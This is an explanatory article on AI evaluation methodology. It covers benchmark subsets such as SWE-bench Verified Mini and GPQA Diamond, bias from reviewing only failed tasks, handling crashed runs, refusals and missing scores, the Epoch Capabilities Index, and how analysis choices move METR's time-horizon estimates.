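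Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard uses 50 tasks, which it describes as a random subset. *SWE-Replay* (2026) reports that these tasks need 5 GB of storage, compared with 130 GB for all 500, and that their difficulty and pass rates are similar to those of the full set.

Other small subsets are clearly not random. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) uses 25 tasks from Django and 25 from the documentation tool Sphinx, and lists them all. These tasks are fine for comparing versions of an agent, but a score on them isn't an estimate of the score on the full test, which covers 12 projects.

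Sometimes the subset depends on who is available to help. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) needed maintainers of the original projects to review code written by models. The researchers recruited four, from three projects that supply 95 of the 500 tasks, and checked that models' pass rates on those tasks were typical of the whole test. The 95 tasks are therefore unlikely to be unusually easy or hard for models, but these maintainers could still be stricter or more lenient than those of the other nine projects.

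### When the subset becomes the benchmark

A subset can become better known than the test it came from. Experts wrote 546 multiple-choice science questions for GPQA, and other experts and skilled non-experts then tried to answer them. GPQA Diamond contains 198 of these questions. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), a question qualified if both experts got it right and most of the non-experts got it wrong. GPQA's lead author adds, in an essay hosted by NYU, that a question also qualified if one expert was right and the other had made a clear mistake.

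This rule relies on people's answers, so it doesn't obviously favor any model, but it does change what the human scores mean. Experts answered 65% of the full collection correctly, and non-experts 34%. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* and *USA* (2026) both apply these figures to the Diamond questions. The original experts must have scored much higher than 65% on those questions, because most of the ones they got wrong were removed. GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% on Diamond and the experts' 65% are therefore scores on different sets of questions. The original experts' results on Diamond wouldn't be a fair baseline either, since the selection guarantees a high score. A fair baseline would require new experts to answer the 198 Diamond questions.

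### Text-only scores and the Hungarian case

Some tests mix text with images, and a model that can't process images can take only the text questions, as o3-mini did on Humanity's Last Exam. Suppose 20% of a test's questions include images. Model A scores 40% on the text questions and 25% on the image questions, for 37% overall. Model B takes only the text questions and scores 39%. A table listing these two scores as 37% and 39% puts B ahead, although A did better on the text questions and B can't take the rest. The table should compare the models on the text questions alone. If the target claim covers questions with images, the table should also give B's score with those questions counted as failures, which is 31%.

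A score can also mislead when it comes from a different part of the test than the scores it is compared with. Researchers often divide a dataset into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set for the final score. *Racka* (Csibi, Gortka and colleagues, 2026) presents a small Hungarian language model adapted from Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and reports its results on HuLU, a set of Hungarian language tasks whose official leaderboard uses a held-out test set. *Made in Hungary* (Osváth, Molnár and colleagues, 2026) points out that these results came from the public validation set, and that *Racka* discloses this only in the caption of its results table. Anyone who compared them with the leaderboard would be comparing scores on different questions.

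According to the same caption, the team trained the model for the tasks in two ways and took the better result. If the team used the validation questions to choose, the reported scores will tend to be too high, for the same reason as in the best-of-ten example.

Nobody has measured how much difference the choice of questions made. Osváth and colleagues did not rerun HuLU, which they consider unsuited to this kind of model. They retested Racka on five other benchmarks and found it almost 16 points behind Qwen3-4B on average, whereas the original study had found the two level. They attribute that change to the test settings, mainly whether the models could reason before answering. Osváth and colleagues work at the research centre that built some of Racka's rivals, though they criticise those models as well.

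### Looking for faults only among failures

Removing broken tasks is one of the best reasons to score only part of a test, but it can bias the score if evaluators look for faults only where the model failed, just as regrading only the failures does. Suppose 50 of 500 tasks are faulty, and the faults have nothing to do with whether a model passes. Model A passes 350 tasks, so it passes about 35 of the faulty ones and fails about 15. If evaluators review every task and remove all 50 faulty ones, the score is 315/450, still 70%. If they review only the failures, they remove 15 tasks and the score rises to 350/485, or 72.2%.

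This also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose model B passes 350 tasks too, and its results correlate with A's at 0.5. B will have passed about 5 of the 15 tasks that the team removed, so its score becomes 345/485, or 71.1%. A now leads by a point only because the team picked those 15 tasks from among A's failures.

The gap can be much larger with real models. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found about 82 faulty tasks among those its o3 model often failed. Claude Opus 5 failed 15 of the 500 tasks in Vals AI's test, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. If o3 had solved none of the 82, deleting them would raise its score from about 69% to about 83%, while Opus 5 could gain at most 3 points.

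Faults can also produce undeserved passes. In its later audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI looked for tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. Human reviewers judged this to be the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, and an automated review supervised by researchers found it in 4.1%. If these tasks were not counted, OpenAI's two estimates of the broken share would be about 23% and 25%. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post about a separate audit of the whole set, found that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable. A team that deletes the unsolvable tasks but keeps those with weak tests will raise scores.

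Automated searches for faulty questions can also bias a score. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) ranks questions as suspicious when strong models agree on an answer that differs from the official one. This method flagged 6 of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions that the study treated as sound. Strong models seem to have chosen a tempting wrong option on these six, so deleting the questions would erase real mistakes. GPT-6 Astra's score of 96.3% means it got about seven of 198 questions wrong, so wrongly deleting six questions could remove nearly all of its mistakes. But GPQA's lead author expects a few Diamond questions to contain errors, so some of those seven answers may be right.

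When medical researchers recheck only some of a test's results, they sometimes keep the original score. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* compared a new test for joint infections with a standard method and investigated only the samples on which the two disagreed. It reported the findings but did not use them to recalculate the test's accuracy. A benchmark team that has reviewed only the failures could do the same.

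### Conditions for a sound subset

A similar problem arises in drug trials when researchers discover that some patients should not have been enrolled. EMEA's *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2006) gives four conditions for excluding such patients without risk of bias. These conditions are easy to apply to benchmarks.

| Condition in a drug trial | Equivalent for a benchmark |
|---|---|
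| Researchers measured the entry criterion before assigning treatments | Check the tasks before any model takes the test |
| They can detect violations completely objectively | Run each official solution and record whether it passes |
| They examine all patients equally closely | Check every task, including those that models solve |
| They exclude every violation they detect | Drop every task that fails the check |

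If a fault in a task is found only after the results are in, someone who doesn't know which models passed the task can decide whether it breaks a rule written beforehand.

A comparison is also fair only if it uses the same subset of tasks for every model. If a rival's published score covers more tasks, only the tasks both models were tested on should count. Readers can easily make this comparison if testers publish the result for each task. Otherwise, they have to use the bounds.

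The report should give both the subset score and the full score, list the omitted tasks, and explain why each was omitted. If the tester couldn't run some tasks, the worst-case bounds can replace the full score. Epoch AI comes close to this by explaining why it dropped 16 tasks, giving the largest possible effect as 3.2 points, and checking the actual effect on one model. OpenAI kept its subset fixed and listed the omitted tasks, but gave no range for the full test. It could have added to its footnote that GPT-5's score on all 500 tasks was between 71.5% and 76.1%.

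## What happens when missing results are filled in?

Another way to deal with a missing result is to fill in a number, which people often do without noticing. A tester who scores every crashed run as zero has filled in a value. Someone who averages only a model's available scores is assuming that the missing ones would have the same average.

### Why results go missing

Results go missing when runs crash or hit a time limit, models refuse questions, or testers run out of money before they reach the longest tasks. Developers also publish scores on some benchmarks but not others. As a result, most combinations of model and benchmark have no public score. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks, which covered only 7.6% of the combinations. After they removed models and benchmarks with few scores, 84 models and 133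 benchmarks remained, with scores for 23.3% of the combinations.

Missing results can bias a score, depending on why they are missing. If the reason has nothing to do with the results themselves, statisticians call the data "missing completely at random". For example, a power cut might destroy the logs of 50 random tasks out of 500. The other 450 are still a random sample, so the score is slightly less precise but not biased.

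Results are "missing at random" if recorded facts fully explain which ones are missing. The name is confusing because the gaps can follow a clear pattern. In a discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI says it prioritizes testing leading models, so its coverage of smaller ones is spottier. A plain average of its results would mostly reflect the leading models. But if whether Epoch tests a model depends only on its size, an analyst can estimate the missing scores of small models from the scores of small models that were tested.

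If a result's value affects whether it is reported, the data are "missing not at random". This happens when a developer runs a benchmark, dislikes the score and leaves it out of the announcement. The published scores don't show how low the missing one was, or even whether the developer ran the test.

### Crashes, timeouts and refusals

When a run produces no result, a tester can count it as a failure, drop it or run it again. Suppose model A attempts 100 tasks, solves 64, gets 16 wrong and runs out of time on 20. Model B finishes all 100 and solves 70.

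| Treatment of A's 20 timeouts | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 64/100 = 64% | 70% |
| Drop them | 64/80 = 80% | 70% |
| Rerun them, if a slow server was to blame | 80/100 = 80% | 70% |
| Rerun them, if the tasks were too hard for A | 66/100 = 66% | 70% |

Counting timeouts as failures measures how often a user who tries once will get a solution. Dropping them measures how often the model is right when it finishes. Rerunning them measures how often it would succeed on working equipment, if the equipment caused the timeouts. On the second try, A solves 16 of the 20 tasks in the third row, the same 80% rate as before, but only 2 in the last row.

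Each rule for handling missing results can favor one model over another. Counting every failed run as zero penalizes a model whose developer has unreliable servers. Dropping timeouts rewards a model that gets stuck on hard tasks. If a model crashed its own run, a rerun gives it an extra attempt.

*Benchmark Factory* (2026), a study of automatically built benchmarks, counted runs that produced no output as failures. These made up 10% of GPT-5.4's runs and 7% of GPT-5.5's. If both models solved 60% of the tasks on which they produced output, this rule alone would put GPT-5.5 ahead by 1.8 points (55.8% to 54.0%). In the same study, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 60.6% at high reasoning effort and 54.4% at low effort. The rule has much less effect on this gap because between 12% and 13% of runs produced no output at every effort setting. But dropping those runs would raise the high-effort score to about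 69%.

How to treat a missing result depends on why it is missing, which evaluators can't tell from the overall score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to read transcripts of failed runs, document any problems and decide whether to rerun the affected parts. It doesn't set a rule for scoring a crashed run, so the evaluator needs to write one before the test.

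Refusals need a different rule because the model did respond. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 biology questions and answers 63 of the other 70 correctly. Its score is 63% if refusals count as failures and 90% if the tester drops them. A customer who wants help with biology should use the 63%. But if the claim is that the model lacks dangerous knowledge, 63% could be falsely reassuring, because someone might get past the safeguards. The 90% isn't reliable either, since the refused questions may be harder than the rest. A better test of dangerous knowledge would use a version of the model without safeguards.

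Testers also have to find the refusals. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that some are subtle and suggests searching transcripts for typical phrases or scanning them with a language model, as CAISI did to find cheating.

### Two models and three tests

Gaps cause more trouble when someone combines several benchmarks into one number. Suppose model X scores 80, 70 and 20 on three tests. Model Y scores 82 and 72 on the first two, and its developer doesn't report the third, which is much harder.

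| How to treat Y's missing score | X's mean | Y's mean | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the scores that exist | 56.7 | 77.0 | Y, by 20.3 |
| Assume Y keeps its two-point lead and scores 22 | 56.7 | 58.7 | Y, by 2.0 |
| Y really scored 10, and its developer withheld it | 56.7 | 54.7 | X, by 2.0 |

Averaging only the existing scores gives Y an advantage for skipping the hard test. Filling in 22 removes that advantage. It's a sensible guess if Y's developer never ran the test, but a bad one if the developer withheld a low score. Y has the higher mean only if its third score is above 16, and the other five scores can't show whether it is. Worst-case bounds would put Y's mean between 51.3 and 84.7.

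Outside evaluators can sometimes supply a missing score, but they are more likely to do so for some kinds of test than others. In Reuel and colleagues' data, reporting by the developer alone was more common on agentic benchmarks (15.1%) than on safety benchmarks (0.8%).

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which Epoch AI developed with researchers from Google DeepMind. It gives each model m a capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α:

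score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A benchmark's slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should therefore score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

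The method links benchmarks through models that were tested on more than one. If the same models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the second must be harder, so a model tested only on the second can still be placed on the scale. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about 19% of the possible combinations. They left out models with scores on fewer than four benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the current version uses 41 benchmarks and requires each model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90% after normalization. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a 90% credible interval.

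The index fits the equation only to the scores that exist, without filling in the missing ones, but the fitted equation still implies a value for each gap. In the example of X and Y, if the three tests had equal slopes, Y's small lead on the first two would imply a score of about 22 on the third. The index would therefore rank Y above X, as filling in the gap did.

Filling in missing results is reasonable only if, after the equation accounts for the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, whether a score is missing doesn't depend on what it would have been. Leading models can skip easy benchmarks without biasing the index much, because the equation accounts for difficulty. But it can't correct for a developer withholding scores because they are lower than expected.

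Suppose a model with a true capability of 145.4 takes eight benchmarks with ARC-AGI's difficulty and slope. It scores 60% on four of them and 40% on the other four. Its estimated capability would be 145.4 using all eight scores, but about 147.3 using only the four higher ones. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index came out. At that rate, withholding the four lower scores would make the model's implied time horizon about 30% longer.

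Epoch AI acknowledges that developers might publish only their best scores and that relying on these alone could bias the index. It also uses its own evaluations and independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they are favorable. This reduces the problem most for the models and benchmarks that outsiders test.

The index also assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. This works fairly well because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. But Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which includes images. If a Claude model had no GeoBench score, the equation's prediction would probably be too high. Kearns adds that the common ability researchers extract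 from benchmark scores often mostly reflects model size. A prediction based on it may then be close to what models of that size usually score, which would be misleading for an unusually good small model.

People fit the scale even less well. Most score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and near chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models do the opposite. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore uses four abilities instead of one. Using more abilities can describe unusual models better, but it requires more scores, and there may still be few scores for any one ability.

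### Predicting a score from a few questions

Similar methods can fill in most of a single benchmark. In 2024, Polo and colleagues introduced tinyBenchmarks, which works roughly as follows:

1. Collect the answers of many earlier models to every question.
2. Use them to estimate each question's difficulty and how well it separates strong models from weak ones.
3. Choose a small set of questions that represents the whole test, and give only these to the new model.
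4. Estimate the new model's ability from its answers and predict how it would do on the rest.

*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) notes that methods of this kind need results for all the earlier models on the same questions, and that developers often don't publish such results.

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks, allowing each new model only 50 questions. One experiment divided the models at random into earlier and new ones. In another, the earlier models were the weakest half and the new ones were the best 30%, which is closer to what happens when a company releases a better model.

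| Method | Average error, new models similar to earlier ones | Average error, new models better than earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random questions | 4.8 points | 4.6 points |
| GP-IRT, the main tinyBenchmarks method | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| 50 random questions plus regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| 50 random questions plus a correction | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Average of 100 random questions | 3.3 | 3.1 |

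The regression did better than GP-IRT when the new models were similar to the earlier ones, but its error rose to 13.6 points when the new models were better, because the patterns it had learned no longer held. GP-IRT lost its advantage but didn't break down, perhaps because it combines its prediction with a weighted average of the new model's actual answers. For almost every method that used earlier models, errors also tended to be larger when a new model's pattern of right and wrong answers differed from theirs.

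The method with a correction is safer because it uses earlier models only to judge whether the sample was unusually easy or hard. Suppose a model answers 60% of 50 questions correctly on a test of 1,000. A prediction based on earlier models says that it should get 62% of those 50 and 58% of the other 950. The sample was probably too easy, so the estimate falls to

60 + 0.95 × (58 − 62) = 56.2%

If the predictions are worthless, the correction averages out to about zero. But for new and better models, asking 100 random questions was more accurate than any method that used 50, so a tester who is able to ask the extra questions usually should.

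### Predicting one benchmark from others

Zeng and Papailiopoulos predict a model's overall score on a benchmark from its scores on other benchmarks. Their program, BenchPress, combines the model's general level, the benchmark's general level and two further factors that capture patterns across models and benchmarks. When they hid half of each model's known scores, the median error was 4.6 points. The program ordered 83.8% of model pairs correctly on a benchmark, and 92.1% when the true gap was at least 5 points.

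The program also predicted the scores of 27 models using only models released earlier. The median error was 9.2 points when the program was given one score for the new model, 4.8 when it was given five and 2.6 when it was given ten. Part of this improvement is automatic, because each known score counted as an error of zero. If ten scores were known for a model with 25 published scores, ten of the 25 errors would be zero.

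Some models were about 40 times harder to predict than others. Errors rose when Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed very similar models from the data. A new kind of model may well have no close match, and they warn that the program can't reliably predict such models.

Tests like these also can't show how well a method predicts scores that developers withheld. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) explains that naturally missing entries have no known true value to check against. Researchers have to hide published scores instead, usually at random. The 4.6-point error therefore describes published scores, and errors on withheld ones could be much larger. Even a perfect prediction would only match what a developer or leaderboard would probably report, because the data mix different harnesses and settings.

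### When to fill a gap, and how

Ranking only the models with complete results can be worse than filling in the missing ones. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos' data, such a ranking could include 42 models if it used 4 benchmarks but only 6 if it used 13, and those 6 would not be typical.

Dropping missing results can also introduce a bias that imputation would remove. Suppose a test has 100 tasks that are cheap to run and 100 that are expensive. The tester runs all the cheap tasks and a random 50 of the expensive ones. The model solves 90 of the cheap tasks and 20 of the expensive ones, or 73.3% of the 150 it tried. The 50 skipped tasks are probably about as hard as the 50 expensive ones it tried. Filling them in at the same 40% success rate gives 130 out of 200, or 65%, which is a much better estimate of its score on the full test.

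The best remedy is to run the missing test. Artificial Analysis's *Capability Indexes Methodology* says the firm runs every component benchmark itself before combining the scores, so a developer can't improve its ranking by withholding a result. This costs more than filling in the missing result, and it isn't possible if the model is no longer available or the benchmark is private.

Anyone who fills in missing scores should mark them in the table and report what share of the values they filled in. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026), a study of how to shorten benchmarks, reports filling in 47,521 results, or 4.29% of the total. Completing Zeng and Papailiopoulos' table would mean predicting a much larger share, more than three quarters of it. The same rule applies to missing facts about tasks. For example, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports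 that 29% of METR's tasks use an expert's value for the human time.

The error bar should also include the uncertainty of the filled-in values. If BenchPress's errors followed a normal distribution, a median error of 4.6 points would mean a standard deviation of about 7. Y's predicted third score would then be 22 give or take 7, which adds 2.3 points of uncertainty to Y's mean. Y leads X by 2.0 points, so the chance that it really leads is about 80%. One way to include this uncertainty is multiple imputation, which draws many plausible values for each gap, repeats the analysis with each, and adds the spread of the results to the error bar.

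The most accurate single guesses at missing results may not be the best for drawing conclusions from the data. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) compared ten ways to fill gaps in surveys and found that ranking them by accuracy would not have identified the best ones for this purpose. A likely reason is that filling every gap with the most probable answer makes the data look more uniform than they are.

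The predicted score of 80% may be too high if Y's developer withheld the real score because it was low. The analyst can report how far below the prediction the missing score would have to be to change the conclusion, which for Y is 6 points. The analyst should also show the comparison without filled-in values. Y leads by 77 to 75 on the two tests with reported scores for both models, and has no reported score on the third.

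## How far do such choices move one widely cited measurement, METR's time horizon?

METR's time horizon is one of the most influential measurements of AI progress. METR plots the length of task that each model completes 50% of the time against the model's release date, and that length rises exponentially. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling the measurement "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs." METR has published its data and recalculated the results under different rules, so outsiders can see how much each choice matters.

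### How METR calculates a time horizon

The version of the test METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks in 79 families. Of these, 66 are very short tasks, 157 come from a collection called HCAST, and 5 come from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems in which the model tries to optimise a result. Nearly all involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.

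METR first measures how long each task takes a skilled human. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years of experience to attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is √(1 × 4), or two hours.) The professionals are new to the code they work on, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a freelancer or new hire.

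Each model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and p is 50%. Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives an 80% time horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β).

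For Claude Opus 4.6, the curve has an h of about 12 hours and a β of about 0.6. It predicts that the model will succeed at 82% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. The model's 80% time horizon is only about 70 minutes, so a buyer who needs fairly reliable work would judge the model very differently by that figure than by the 12-hour one.

A 50% success rate can average over tasks a model always completes and tasks it always fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of all sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. The expected figure would be about 60% if the curve were right and the runs were independent. Repeated runs on the same tasks therefore add less information than they would if they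 were independent.

METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size to limit the influence of large families. A family of 16 tasks therefore has four times the total weight of a single-task family, instead of 16 times. METR computes confidence intervals by resampling families, then tasks, then attempts.

### What METR fixed in advance

The time horizon is an independent measurement, and most of its tasks are private. Descriptions and solutions are public for 34 of the 228 tasks (15%), each with a request not to train on it. When METR tests an open-weight model on another company's servers, it looks for a company that doesn't keep the data.

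METR sets some of the rules before a model takes the test. It chooses a harness and fixes problems on a small development set, then runs the model on a separate, larger test set. It also promises that once a model is public, it will publish every estimate it is confident in.

After seeing the results, human reviewers examine suspicious runs and may change their scores. Such changes roughly halved GPT-5.4's horizon. METR may also have to repair tasks or restart runs. It doesn't test every model, and it must judge whether an estimate is reliable. These steps can make the measurement more accurate, but they give METR more discretion than a fully precommitted evaluation would.

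The pool of tasks was even less fixed. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It also changed the definition or human time of 53 others. If those 53 were all old tasks, only 102 of the 228 were unchanged. The added tasks had passed quality checks since the original study. METR changed or removed tasks mainly because they were confusing, had faulty scoring, or let models pass without doing the work. It acknowledges that it had no "rigid selection criteria".

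| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, later version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose, which made progress look faster. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. Most of the difference came from changes to the tasks and from chance. METR also changed its testing software, but this had little effect when it ran three models on the new tasks with both systems.

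The new estimates were generally inside the old confidence intervals, but this is less reassuring than it sounds, because those intervals show how much a result might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and two-thirds of the new suite came from the old one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

METR had good reasons to expand the suite. Raising the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 narrowed the uncertainty about the best models. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval, for example, fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. Nothing suggests that METR chose tasks to produce a faster trend, but a rule for selecting tasks, written in advance, would have made this possibility easier to rule out, because METR already had results for many models.

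### Claude Opus 4.6 under different rules

In March 2026, METR published a note on how much its analysis choices affect its time-horizon estimates. The note focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, at 11 hours and 59 minutes. Few tasks are long enough to test such a model near its limit, so its estimate depends more on assumptions than weaker models' estimates do.

| Change | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
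|---|---|
| Count only private tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6; generally within 5–10% for other models |
| Use a different curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Correct a mistake in the fitting | Up to 20% lower for recent models |
| Adjust for noise in human times | Perhaps 30% lower for leading models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |
| Cap human times at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
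| Drop the family weights or the shortest tasks | Less than 10% either way |

The mistake was a term in the fitting program that made every curve too shallow. METR corrected it on 3 March, so the figure of 11 hours and 59 minutes already includes the correction.

A strong model passes most of the tasks in the suite, so the data show fairly well the task length at which its success rate is around 80%, but the length at which the curve reaches 50% depends largely on the slope. If a model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks, a slope of 1 gives it a 50% time horizon of 4 hours, while a slope of 0.6 gives it about 10 hours.

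Failures on very easy tasks can also make the curve too shallow. Under the logistic formula, a strong model should pass almost all of these tasks, so even a few failures change the fit substantially. When METR changed every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

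METR tried other curves, including some that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. To compare them, it left out each task family in turn and predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model was the most accurate. METR's figures imply that this curve would give Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours and 20 minutes, about 30% lower than the published one.

Counting only private tasks reduced the horizon even more, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. This could be a sign of contamination, but METR traced nearly all of the difference to RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public. Four of them left room for improvement over Claude Opus 4.5:

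| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 success rate | Opus 4.6 success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small chatbot | 0% | 100% |
| Run a code-writing model in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Small scaling-law experiment | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a model's embedding | 50% | 100% |

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks. METR ran simple checks and found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. The model is also unusually good at other optimisation problems, so METR thinks the scores are probably genuine.

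That explanation is plausible, but the private-only result can't confirm it. Removing the public tasks removes every RE-Bench task, so the horizon would fall whether the model had seen the answers or was just good at optimisation. New private optimisation tasks would be a better test. Even if the scores are genuine, a few tasks can change the estimated horizon by almost five hours.

The corrections partly overlap, so together they lower Opus 4.6's horizon less than their separate effects would imply. Multiplying the separate reductions for the private tasks, the shared slope and the noise in human times would give about 3 hours and 10 minutes. When METR made all three changes together, it got 5 hours and 36 minutes, and its lowest combined estimate was 5 hours and 9 minutes.

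*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Most of METR's alternative estimates are inside that range, but nearly all are below the published 12 hours, so the true horizon was probably shorter than that unless the human times were too low. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

### How long do the tasks really take people?

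Of the human times, 29% are experts' estimates rather than measurements. Estimates are much more common among long tasks, which matter most for the newest models' horizons. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

Some times are missing because nobody finished the task, so METR can't assume that the tasks without measured times resemble the others.

The times that METR does have are noisy. It estimates that 80% of individual measurements are within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. Averaging four successful attempts reduces the factor for measured times to about 1.6.

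Noise would matter less if it only made the horizons less precise, but it can also bias them. The tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to be ones whose lengths METR overestimated. A model that completes them then gets credit for doing more work than it did. METR used a method called SIMEX to estimate the effect:

1. Add random errors to the human times and recalculate the horizon.
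2. Repeat this many times at several levels of added noise.
3. Fit a trend to the results and extend it backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise at all.

This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours and 38 minutes. The method depends on the trend continuing where there are no data, and the trend is uncertain. When METR added about as much noise as it thinks the data already contain, the horizon increased by anywhere from 0% to 150%.

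A different problem makes the human times too short. METR takes the geometric mean of successful attempts only, and people who give up might have needed much longer. If two people finish a task in 2 and 3 hours and two others give up, the task's recorded length is about 2.4 hours. If the other two would have finished in 8 and 12 hours, the geometric mean for all four would be about 4.9 hours.

METR mentioned this problem in March but had not corrected for it. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If this correction and METR's 30% reduction for noise both applied to the same model, they would roughly cancel out.

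Including the uncertainty in human times also widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. That figure assumes that the errors vary from task to task. If METR's participants were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals, every horizon could be wrong in the same direction. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

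The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and the true trend would be steeper. Outsiders could check this only if METR released more data about who attempted each task.

### Does ten times longer mean equally harder?

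METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, so going from 3 minutes to 30 should be as big a step for a model as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by using data from 26 models to estimate the relationship between time and difficulty without assuming its shape.

They found that task difficulty hardly increases between task lengths of about 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily again. A model that goes from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both changes look the same on METR's graph.

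On average, the new curves predicted results on held-out families better than METR's best logistic curve by all 12 measures, although the differences for individual models were mostly inconclusive. The biggest changes were for six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of these horizons moved outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves were nearly the same.

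Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizon estimates did. METR's graph may therefore be a good measure of overall ability on these tasks even where its figures in minutes and hours are wrong.

They do not challenge the exponential trend, but they warn that nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising steadily for tasks longer than those in the suite. If it levels off again, a small improvement could make the horizon jump from days to weeks.

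### The critics and METR's replies

METR largely agrees with the criticism that its graph depends on very few long tasks. It considers the choice of tasks the biggest source of uncertainty, often large enough to change a horizon by a factor of 2 in either direction. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing task suite.

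METR publishes the suite's subjects and some of its tasks, so developers also know what kinds of task to prepare for, and a model may have practised tasks similar to the private ones. Filtering out the public tasks doesn't detect this, because such practice would raise scores on both public and private tasks. The small differences METR found for most models are therefore good evidence against widespread memorisation of the public tasks, but weak evidence against this broader preparation.

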